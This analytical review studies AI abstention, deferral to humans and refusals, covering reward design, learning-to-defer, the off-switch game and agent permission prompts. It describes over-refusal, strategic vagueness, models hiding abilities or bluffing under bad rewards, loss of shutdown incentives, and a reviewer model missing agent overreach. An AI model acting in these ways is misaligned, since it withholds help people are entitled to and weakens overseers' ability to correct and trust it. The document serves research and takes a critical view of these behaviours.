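A more serious worry is that a capable model might decline in order to look careful or to keep its work away from reviewers. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, includes "strategic vagueness" among the behaviours it tries to detect. Signs of this vagueness include qualifiers that leave room for later denial and a show of responsibility that avoids legal or reputational risk. A model that is cautious for strategic reasons may be more likely to be vague than to refuse outright, because raters strongly dislike refusals.

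None of the experiments above shows a model doing this on its own. In the arithmetic test and the confidence experiments, the researchers chose rewards under which declining or giving up could earn a higher reward, and training moved the models in that direction. When they changed the penalty or the weight, the behaviour changed. The rewards are enough to explain these results, even if the model doesn't care how it looks or know that anyone is reviewing it.

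Evidence that a model has information it doesn't report isn't enough to show intent either. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to detect from their Datalog model's activations whether a statement followed from the rules. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, and it still separated true statements from false ones with a discrimination of 0.92 to 0.99. These models still represented the truth while giving false replies, and a badly set reward is enough to explain why.

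Bottman and Oblomkov cite studies in which researchers prompted or fine-tuned models to hide an ability, and in which editing the models' activations could restore it. These studies show that models can hide abilities, but not that they would do so without being told or trained to.

Better evidence would come from asking a model the same questions with and without a notice that an expert will review the answers. If the model declined more often under review, even though the answers it withheld were just as good, caution about the questions themselves would not explain the difference. Even then, the model might have learned the habit in training because reviewers had caught and penalized its errors.

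In fact, ordinary rewards could produce something that looks like avoiding scrutiny. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 point, an error that a reviewer catches costs 9, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 1 point per answer if reviewers catch no errors. If they catch half of its errors, it earns

$$0.8+0.1-0.1\times 9=0,$$

and if they catch all of them, it loses a point per answer. The model would then learn to decline where reviewers are good at finding mistakes and to answer freely where they are not. This is the reverse of what the proposal intends, and it requires no plan on the model's part.

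### Why detection is hardest without an answer key

Not allowing a model to say "I don't know" reveals the answer it withheld, but nobody can grade that answer without an answer key. If the model gives the same answer on repeated attempts, it probably had a settled answer and withheld it. The model could still be consistently wrong, so declining may have been sensible.

Definitions of dishonest refusal tend to depend on the facts being known. *Refusal Steering* (2025), which classifies the ways models refuse sensitive requests, describes "feigned ignorance" as pretending not to know well-established facts. Its signs include phrases such as "I'm not sure" and suggestions to look up basic information. An auditor can apply this definition to a model that claims never to have heard of evolution, but not to one that says it doesn't know whether a new legal argument would succeed, because a model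 that really was unsure would be right to say the same thing.

Probes have a similar limitation. Bottman and Oblomkov could train theirs because they knew which Datalog statements were true. A probe trained on checkable questions might work on ones that can't be checked, but nobody could confirm that it did.

### Setting the credit

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which lets a model stop partway through its reasoning, treats the reward for abstaining as an adjustable setting that controls how often the model abstains. Small changes in such a reward can have large effects. Arora and colleagues trained a small program to find its way through mazes, with the option of walking to a nearby safe square instead. Every maze had a solution. With one standard method, use of the safe square fell towards zero when the reward for reaching it was 0.1. At 0.2, the program still solved some mazes but soon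 stopped improving. At every tested reward of 0.3 or more, it quickly learned to head for the safe square every time.

Developers should therefore measure the success rate of the model they are about to train instead of copying a credit or penalty that worked for another model. They can also start with a large reward for successful attempts and reduce it once the model has improved, as Bottman and Oblomkov recommend.

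On harder Datalog problems, models that first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and refutations were still 78% to 82% honest after 160 further steps at a lower reward. Models that trained at the lower reward from the start ended at 20% to 47%. The equivalent for abstention, which was not tested, would be to start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves.

Arora and colleagues tried a related approach that ties the credit for abstaining to the model's current success rate. The model learned a useful policy in the maze this way, but it did better with the logarithmic objective that they also used for mathematics.

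All of these methods depend on knowing how often the model succeeds. On uncheckable questions, a developer knows only how often the grader approves. Adjusting the credit for abstaining to match that approval rate would stabilize the rate of abstention without making it any more accurate. It would be safer to set the credit on similar questions that have an answer key, then watch for sudden changes on the uncheckable ones.

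### Asking for reasons

If a developer required a reason for every refusal and rewarded only good ones, the wording would be a poor guide to which reasons were good, as Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models show. In 59% of the 44 refusals the researchers examined, the stated reason was effort or time, as in "This is taking too long." In another 23% it was the difficulty of the puzzle, in 14% it was a contradiction or some other impasse, and in the rest it was the number of cases to check.

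The stated reasons for declining were similar whether declining avoided an error or gave up a puzzle that a less cautious model often solved. They also changed with the penalty for a wrong answer. At low penalties, the explanations mostly cited time, and at high penalties they more often cited the puzzle's difficulty. A developer who read them might conclude that the models with high penalties had been given harder puzzles, when only the penalty was different.

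Developers can test some reasons, however. If a model says it ran out of time or is missing a document, a developer can give it more time or the document and see whether it answers. "The evidence is mixed" is much harder to test, and rewarding it could teach a model to produce thoughtful-sounding reasons, much as the legal model learned to produce citations. A reason should earn extra credit only if someone can check it, and "I don't know" without a reason should still earn more than a wrong answer.

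### Auditing refusals by kind

A single refusal rate combines safety refusals, claims of ignorance, reports of missing information and responses that never reach an answer. These need different fixes. Sahoo and Shenk's model might need only a higher length limit, while Bottman and Oblomkov's arithmetic model needed a smaller penalty. An audit should record the kind of refusal as well as the subject, and compare both with the model's behaviour before training.

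To test a model's claims of ignorance, auditors could mix in questions that look uncheckable but whose answers they know, such as forecasts about events after the model's training data ends or legal disputes that a court has decided in a ruling not yet made public. If they didn't allow the model to answer "I don't know" to those questions, they could estimate how often it declines when it would have been right. The estimate would apply to the remaining questions only if the model treats both kinds alike, so the planted questions should match the others in subject, length and difficulty.

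Auditors should also examine answers and refusals at similar rates. If they examine only answers, they will never record an unnecessary refusal as a mistake, and any penalty based on the audit will make models decline more.

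## Handing the question to a person

A model that abstains leaves the user to look elsewhere for an answer. If it instead defers to a person, the result also depends on how well that person handles the question. Researchers call the problem of deciding when to defer "learning to defer".

Let $e_M$ be the chance that the model would get a question wrong, $e_H$ the chance that the person would, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm of one error. Deferring is better on average when

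$$e_H+c<e_M.$$

Suppose a model is 70% sure that a contract clause is enforceable, and a lawyer gets such questions wrong 15% of the time. If an error costs 1 unit, answering has an expected cost of 0.30. If consulting the lawyer costs 0.05, deferring has an expected cost of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the model should defer. If consulting the lawyer costs 0.20, the expected cost of deferring rises to 0.35, and the model should answer.

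Chow's rule for abstaining is the special case in which handing over a question always carries the same penalty. When the question goes to a person, the model's confidence is not enough to decide whether to hand it over. The model should answer a question it will probably get wrong if the person is even more likely to get it wrong. It should hand over a question it would answer with 90% confidence if the person is nearly always right and costs little to ask.

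### Training a model to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. Each training example consists of a question, the right answer $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. The model chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the researchers add "defer" to the list as one more option. Training then minimises

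$$-\log P(y)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log P(\text{defer}),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every example pushes the model towards the right answer, and the examples that the expert got right also push it towards deferring.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that fully minimises this loss follows the best rule when asking the expert carries no penalty. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$ and the expert is right with probability $h$, the model scores that answer $p/(1+h)$ and "defer" $h/(1+h)$. With $p=0.6$ and $h=0.8$, the scores are 0.33 and 0.44, so the model defers.

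A simpler method is to train the predictor alone, estimate how often the expert is right, and compare that with how often the predictor is right. Its weakness is that the predictor can't specialise. Suppose the cases fall into two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the predictor is too simple to learn anything but the smaller one properly. If it is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one.

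Joint training is difficult even in simple settings. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study the case where a perfect pair of linear rules exists, one for predicting and one for deferring. They prove that even then, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does much better than coin flipping, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They offer an exact method for moderately sized problems and an approximate one for larger problems. The developer can also cap the share of cases that go to the person, whose time is limited.

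A system may hand every decision to a person unless deferrals are capped or carry a realistic penalty. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, saw this in a test with artificial data when the penalty was below 0.05. The system deferred every final decision and was always right, because the simulated person was always right. With a fallible person, a system that deferred this way would pass on that person's mistakes.

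### What happens with real experts

Many tests of learning to defer use simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) reports what its researchers believe is the first test on real medical images read by human experts. On these chest X-rays, the standard two-stage method did worse than a new version that can give the expert some AI guidance with a deferred case. The new version's accuracy on individual findings was above a baseline of 92.3%. The dataset was only moderately large. Also, an expert who receives guidance no longer decides independently, so part of the gain may come from the guidance rather than from better choices about when to defer.

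*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports results from everyday practice. An AI picked out 1,345 mammograms, 12.4% of the total, for an additional review by senior readers. The readers recalled 55 women for further tests, and 11 of them (20%) had cancer, close to the 21.9% the centre sees in routine screening. The readers dismissed more than half of the referrals after looking at earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use.

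The researchers also simulated a stricter setting, which would have referred 896 mammograms, led to 45 recalls and caught 10 of the 11 cancers. Catching the eleventh cancer therefore took 449 more referrals and 10 more recalls. A screening programme that chooses between these settings implicitly chooses a value for $c$.

An AI can perform worse than experts overall and still improve the combined result. *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* simulated a system that cleared the mammograms it was surest about and left the rest to radiologists. The system performed worse than the radiologists at a comparable setting, but the arrangement cut the mammograms they had to read by 41.6% and callbacks from false alarms by 31.1%.

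How the AI is used also matters. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, compared different arrangements and found that using AI to sort cases consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second of two human readers with AI may instead create more disagreements for someone else to resolve.

### Two opposite cases

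Comparing average error rates can still show whether deferring to a person would help much. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking for information and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

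Handing every hard case to one of these physicians would have raised the error rate from 17% to 64%, so it would have made accuracy worse even if the physician's time were free. Deferring selectively could not have helped much. If the AI could identify exactly the cases it missed and passed on only those, accuracy would rise by about 6 percentage points, assuming physicians did as well on them as on the others. Those cases are probably harder for physicians too.

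The comparison might have a different result with other people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that simulated cases don't show how patients would fare.

Research proposals give the opposite result. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would match them 77% of the time. Deferring would cut the error rate from 40% to 23%, which is worthwhile if the burden of asking a person is less than 0.17 times the harm of an error. The model's score is uncertain by about 10 points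 either way, so the true benefit of deferring could be much smaller.

If researchers have limited time, a developer should first send them the pairs in which both proposals address the same research question. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs. Baig and colleagues found signs that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question.

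An "error" here, however, is a disagreement with one researcher's preference, and the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which that researcher felt strongly after a discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussion and without filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. So if a developer deferred to one researcher on an ordinary pair, another researcher would reject the verdict almost half the time. More time might help, since a reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal.

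### When nobody knows either error rate

Both comparisons required something to count as the right answer. Training a model to defer does too. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues note that it needs both the person's answers and the true answers to the same questions. In their example of chest X-rays, the true answer might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while deferred cases go to a different radiologist. A developer could use a panel in the same way for legal or policy questions, but the model would then learn when the person is likely to agree with the panel.

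Treating the expert's own answer as correct would take less effort, but it makes the expert infallible by definition. With $e_H=0$, the model should defer whenever its chance of disagreeing with the expert is greater than $c$. If there is no penalty for asking ($c=0$), it should defer whenever there is any chance of disagreement. The model could not learn from the data that the expert is bad at some kinds of question.

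Screening programmes face a temporary version of this problem. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an AI "safety net" flagged some examinations, and radiologists could reject the warnings. Nobody yet knows whether those rejections spared women needless tests or missed early cancers, and the researchers plan to investigate with two to three years of follow-up. A system trained on the rejections before then would learn to stop giving such warnings, even if some were right.

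When no later event will settle a question, waiting will not reveal the answer. A developer can still compare the model and the person on similar questions with known answers, but their accuracy may fall at different rates as questions become harder to check. The formula then cannot reliably determine whether to defer. Any general policy of deferring on such questions has to rest on something other than a measured advantage in accuracy.

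### Authority over one's own affairs

One such reason is that some decisions belong to a particular person. An AI may be better than a patient or a doctor at estimating how long a treatment would extend the patient's life, but the patient has the right to decide whether the extra months are worth the side effects. The patient keeps that right even if an AI would make fewer errors, and even if the patient later regrets the choice.

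This reason justifies leaving the choice to the patient, but not withholding the survival estimate. An assistant that answered a question about survival rates with "that's a personal decision" would be avoiding a factual question and making the patient's choice harder. The reason also doesn't show who should decide when a choice mainly affects someone else. An employer who asks whether to dismiss a worker has the legal power to decide, but the worker's interests are at stake too.

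Critch and Krueger treat deference to humans as a separate research direction. This includes deferring even when the system believes it knows better than people what is right or what they will later prefer. This requirement is much stronger than the learning-to-defer formula, which would have the system overrule people in exactly those cases. One argument for it is that the system may be wrong to believe it knows better, and people can correct that mistake only if the system lets them.

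### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell put that argument into mathematical form in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine has a plan but is unsure how much a person would value the result. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good or bad, they will allow a good one and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10=6$ on average.

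If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person prevents the harmful outcomes and allows the good ones. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks both kinds of outcome are possible. A machine that is certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting, so in this model a machine's willingness to be switched off comes from its uncertainty about what people want.

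The obvious objection is that people make mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that the plan is good, $G$ its value if it is good, $L$ the harm if it is bad, and $e$ the chance that the person makes the wrong decision about either kind of plan. Waiting beats acting when the harm the person prevents outweighs the benefit they block:

$$(1-p)(1-e)L>p\,e\,G.$$

| Chance that the plan is good | Value if good | Harm if bad | Average value of acting | Waiting beats acting if the person errs less than |
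|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 95% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 | about 34% |

In the first two rows, the benefit and the harm are equal, so the machine should wait only if the person is wrong less often than it is. This is the learning-to-defer rule with no penalty for asking, and a machine confident in its own judgement would often have no reason to wait for a fallible person. In the third row, the machine should wait for someone who is wrong 30% of the time, even though it is wrong only 5% of the time, because blocking one disaster makes up for blocking several good plans.

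The game is least helpful when the reviewer can't judge the plan at all, which is common when answers can't be checked. If a reviewer approves 80% of plans regardless of merit, waiting is worth 80% as much as acting. Waiting is then worse than acting if the plan is good on average, and worse than switching off if it is bad on average. High stakes don't change this, because an uninformed veto blocks the same share of good plans as bad ones.

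People who can't judge a plan in advance may still be able to see it going wrong. Nobody can verify beforehand that a new appointment system will shorten a hospital's waiting times, but the staff will notice within days if patients stop turning up. If an agent changes one clinic first and can restore the old system, the staff can use what they see there to decide whether it should continue. For plans like this, being able to stop an agent partway may matter more than approving its plan at the start. Stopping it doesn't help with harm that is irreversible or that nobody notices.

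Letting the machine do the calculation also creates a problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) shows that if programmers give a machine wrong assumptions about what people value, it can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. People most need the command to work in those cases. A developer who wants a dependable off switch should therefore require the machine to obey it, whether or not the machine calculates that obeying is worthwhile.

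### When people should defer to the AI

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that works out what the person wants can serve them better than one that follows every order. The robot needs a good model of the person to do this, and it does worse when that model leaves out things the person cares about.

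The same reasoning suggests that people should sometimes accept an AI's answer over their own. A physician who overruled MAI-DxO on the hard cases would usually have made the diagnosis worse. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who overrode a model also did slightly worse than they would have by accepting its answers.

But people are not good at choosing when to defer to an AI. Mozannar and colleagues cite research in which people who received an AI's second opinion relied on it too much when it was wrong, and they note that such teams rarely do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects named in its title. A system that decides who answers would avoid this over-reliance, because the person who receives a deferred case doesn't see an AI answer first.

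Choosing between the machine's verdict and the person's can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The machine has only one fact, such as a pattern in a patient's vital signs, and the doctor has only the other, such as something the patient mentioned. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can be right more than half the time on average, but a model that receives both facts is always right.

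They therefore propose that a model ask the person for information and then make the prediction itself. This would suit the mammogram readers, who often dismissed a referral because of an earlier image. But the model would then be consulting the person rather than deferring to them, and this gives up the protection of a human veto.

Nobody has measured how often either an AI or a person is wrong on questions whose answers cannot be checked, so the case for deferring to either one has the same gap. An AI's strong record on diagnoses with known answers is some evidence of its accuracy on those nobody can confirm, and it may justify giving the AI's opinion a lot of weight. Accepting that opinion as final would need stronger evidence, and if people stopped forming their own views, they would also lose one of the few ways to notice that the AI had started to go wrong.

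### Agents that stop to ask

These choices now come up constantly with agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. An agent may stop because it needs an answer from the user, or because its software requires permission for certain actions.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in early 2026, reports that on the most complex tasks Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. When it stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. So it mostly asked for direction, which users can usually give even when they couldn't check the finished work.

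Permission prompts have worked less well. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of them, and that so much clicking led to what it called approval fatigue. Users can also let the agent proceed without asking, which new users did in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

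A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are harmful. A careful user who blocks exactly those five approves 95%. A user who blocks seven at random approves 93% and stops a harmful request only about once in every 300 prompts. Their approval rates are almost the same, but a developer could tell them apart by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful person would refuse.

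Asking people for approval less often may make each request more effective. Anthropic found in its own use that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can do little damage, cut permission prompts by 84%. It has also introduced a mode in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look dangerous. This reviewer missed 17% of the cases in a test on 52 real instances of the agent going beyond what the user wanted. That is a high rate for a safeguard, though it may well be better than a person who approves by habit. In this mode, an AI also decides when to involve a person, so people don't see the dangerous actions it fails to recognize.

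In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported. The draft would require a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

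The learning-to-defer formula lets an agent go ahead if asking a person is burdensome enough. Under Microsoft's ranking, an agent that lacks permission would have to stop, however harmful the delay. This helps when work can't be checked, because an auditor can tell from the records whether the agent had permission without knowing whether its plan was good. But an agent still follows the rule if a person approves its request automatically, so the protection depends on how carefully that person considers requests.

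## What is lost when a system declines, and what users do next

An agent that waits for permission delays the work, and a chatbot that says "I don't know" leaves a question unanswered. How much the user loses depends on whether the missing answer would have been right and on where the user goes instead.

### Counting the right answers withheld

If a system declines 100 questions and would have answered 60 correctly, 60 of the refusals were over-abstention and the other 40 prevented errors. A researcher with an answer key can find these numbers by making the model answer the questions it declined.

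In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined about 63% of SimpleQA questions. When the researchers told it always to guess, its share of right answers rose by only about 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly nine in ten refusals had prevented an error. By contrast, Yue and Vance's most cautious Llama model could name 94% of the former-state capitals it had declined to give.

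Many published figures count something broader. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia articles, then put the questions to 13 models. They assumed the models had seen Wikipedia in training, so they counted every refusal as a false refusal. Of the questions it attempted, Llama-3.1-405B got 26.84% wrong, the lowest share of any model, but it declined 56.77% of all the questions. The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 questions.

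| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.6 | 11.6 | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 43.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.0 | 24.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30.1 | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.8 | 40.1 | 20.0 |

The large Llama model gave 21 fewer correct answers than GPT-4o and 32 fewer wrong ones. It would therefore score higher if a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost more than about two thirds of a point. Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often as the Llama model but was wrong on more than half of its attempts, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a model declines the right questions.

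A model can be trained on an article without retaining every fact in it, so many of these refusals were probably sensible. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models allow a rough estimate of how many. For every 100 questions, the newer version declined 32 fewer than the older one, and gave about 10 more right answers and 22 more wrong ones. If both versions retained about the same amount of information, the older one would have got only about 30% of those extra questions right.

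All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones know much more.

### Current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

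That last measure is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}.$$

Bang and colleagues divide by the number of attempts instead. Artificial Analysis's formula would give GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 91% rather than 45% for the results in the table above.

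A model can have a high rate and still make few errors. If it gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, its rate is 80%, because it answered wrongly on 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. A model that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of only 10%, although it makes more errors and is far less useful. A model that declines everything would have a rate of 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the list, at 1%.

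The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so we can use it to work out how the leading models' answers broke down. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered about 37%. Compared with Fable 5.1, it made about two fewer errors for each right answer it gave up, which is a good trade for most purposes. But these figures don't show how much of that 37% it could have answered.

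Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tried to test whether models abstain at the right times. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from the findings of Arctic research papers and gave each one an option to abstain. When the correct answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%.

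Wilcox and colleagues call these false abstentions, but a model that doesn't know what a paper found has good reason to abstain. Their published scores imply that Astra picked the right option about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3%. That would make it right on more than nine in ten of its attempts, which looks like excellent judgement about when to answer.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so the models should have abstained every time. Astra's abstention rate rose only from 63% to 74%, and the average increase across the eight models was 5 percentage points. On a score that counts right answers in the first version and abstentions in the second, Astra came first with 54%, but a model that always abstained would have scored 50%. High abstention rates here seem to reflect a general reluctance to answer more than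 an ability to spot questions with no right option.

### Who loses the answers

Refusals affect some users more than others. Bang and colleagues sorted their questions by how prominent the Wikipedia article was. Llama and Claude models tended to decline more on obscure subjects, so someone asking about a minor composer or a remote district would get fewer answers. For Llama-3.1-405B this may have been justified, because its error rate on the questions it attempted stayed fairly constant as the subjects became more obscure, while the error rate of GPT-4o, which rarely declined, rose.

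Other differences are harder to justify. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked language models about Swiss referendums in several languages. Gemini refused 98% of brief questions in German but 13% when the prompt gave full context. In Romansh, which few Swiss people speak, it refused 54%. With longer prompts, Grok refused 50% to 73% of questions in French and 22% to 27% in German. A voter's chance of getting an answer therefore depended on language and on knowing how much background to include.

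A user's profession can also affect how often a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a supreme-court setting to prompts for small models that an institution could run on its own computers. In French, Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 9 questions on sexual topics to refusing 56. Apertus 8B went from 1 refusal to 27 in French but only from 0 to 4 in German, and Qwen 3 hardly refused in either language. A court clerk working on a sexual assault case has a better reason than most people to ask such questions.

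Refusal rates can also vary with the race or nationality of the people a question is about. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person shown was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. Phi-3.5-Vision also refused most often for Asian people, but the other four models almost never refused. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused prompts naming Mexicans more often than prompts naming any other nationality it tested.

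In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered a survey about abortion while playing people of different backgrounds. It refused at least once for 17% of them, most often when they were young, less educated, more religious or non-White. A researcher using the model to test a questionnaire would lose responses from the people whose experience of stigma the survey was meant to capture.

These are mostly safety refusals by small or older models, so they don't show how evenly current models abstain when they lack information. But that kind of abstention would probably be uneven too. A model's training data covers some places, languages and communities less than others, and a well-calibrated model will decline more questions about them. The remedy is better information, since lowering the confidence required to answer would only give the people who ask those questions more wrong answers.

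### Valuable questions that are hard to check

If a chatbot declines to name a capital city, the user can look it up. Losing a forecast, advice on strategy or a judgement about which research to pursue is more serious, because the user often has nowhere else to look. Such advice is valuable partly because it is hard to check. A company that could cheaply test every strategy would have little need for advice on which to choose.

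Suppose a company must choose between two projects, and the better one is worth $1 million more. Tossing a coin would pick it half the time. A model that picks it 60% of the time would add

$$(0.6-0.5)\times \$1\text{ million}=\$100{,}000$$

on average. A model that answered only when it was at least 75% sure would decline, and the company would lose that gain. The company has to choose a project either way, so giving no answer doesn't avoid the risk of error.

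However, the managers may do better than chance. If they would have chosen correctly 65% of the time and they follow the model instead, the advice costs them $50,000 on average. Whether declining helps or harms them depends on whether their judgement is better than the model's, and when nobody can check the answers, there is no track record to compare.

Forecasts leave a record that shows how far to trust the model. But a company that follows one strategy never sees what the rejected strategy would have produced, and the same is true of a choice between research projects. So a developer can't show whether the errors avoided by having a model decline these questions are worth the loss of its advice.

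### What users do after a refusal

Satisfaction ratings show that people dislike refusals, but people may keep using a product they complain about. Votes and chat logs are better evidence of what they do.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, distinguished refusals on ethical grounds from "technical" refusals, in which a model said it lacked an ability or the necessary information. Technical refusals, which are closer to an admission of ignorance, won 16% of their Chatbot Arena comparisons. This was twice the rate for ethical refusals but less than half the rate for ordinary responses. When compared only with ordinary responses, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

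Users seem to forgive "I can't" more readily than "I won't", but they still usually prefer an answer. Voting for a rival system on Chatbot Arena is like switching to it, except that its answer is already on the screen. In ordinary use, switching takes at least some effort.

Kireyev measured whether people kept talking to the same chatbot after a refusal. People who make risky requests may leave early whatever the response, so Kireyev looked at cases where a model refused a prompt in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another, and compared what similar users did next. For a model called Koala, people were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal, but the gap fell to 3 points with this comparison.

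Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users significantly less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests.

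Many of the users who stayed kept trying to get the answer. Among follow-up messages with text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for example by asking the model to play a character. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of follow-ups were blank messages, which made the model respond again, often with the answer it had just refused to give.

Asking again could also undermine abstention. If a model declines a question 80% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting an answer. Retrying worked well for Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model because many of its refusals came from an unlucky attempt. But if a model declined because it didn't know, a persistent user would get a guess and might mistake it for an answer the model had withheld. A developer who measures coverage only on first attempts would also underestimate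 how many doubtful answers users eventually receive.

Kireyev studied older models, users who were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and refusals of risky requests. The logs also don't show what people did after they left. They may have opened another chatbot, searched the web, asked a colleague or given up. An employee whose approved system keeps declining might paste the question into an unapproved one, and the employer's records would show only that the conversation ended.

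One failure may be enough to lose some users for good. Kireyev cites Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues' 2020 analysis of a banking chatbot, which found that about 45% of long-term departures came after a single failure to make progress. This figure doesn't show how often a failure drives someone away, because many other users may have stayed after one.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people responses ranging from a flat refusal to full help, and had them rate each one on several scales, including how willing they would be to use the system again. People preferred full help even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. Whether a response matched what they expected mattered much more than the motive. Participants were stating intentions about requests the researchers had written, so their answers are weaker evidence of how many people would actually leave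 than the logs are.

### Warnings that people ignore or never see

If users dislike refusals, a developer could answer with a warning instead, but people get used to warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't apply to the patient, but a habit of dismissing irrelevant alerts makes it easier to miss an important one.

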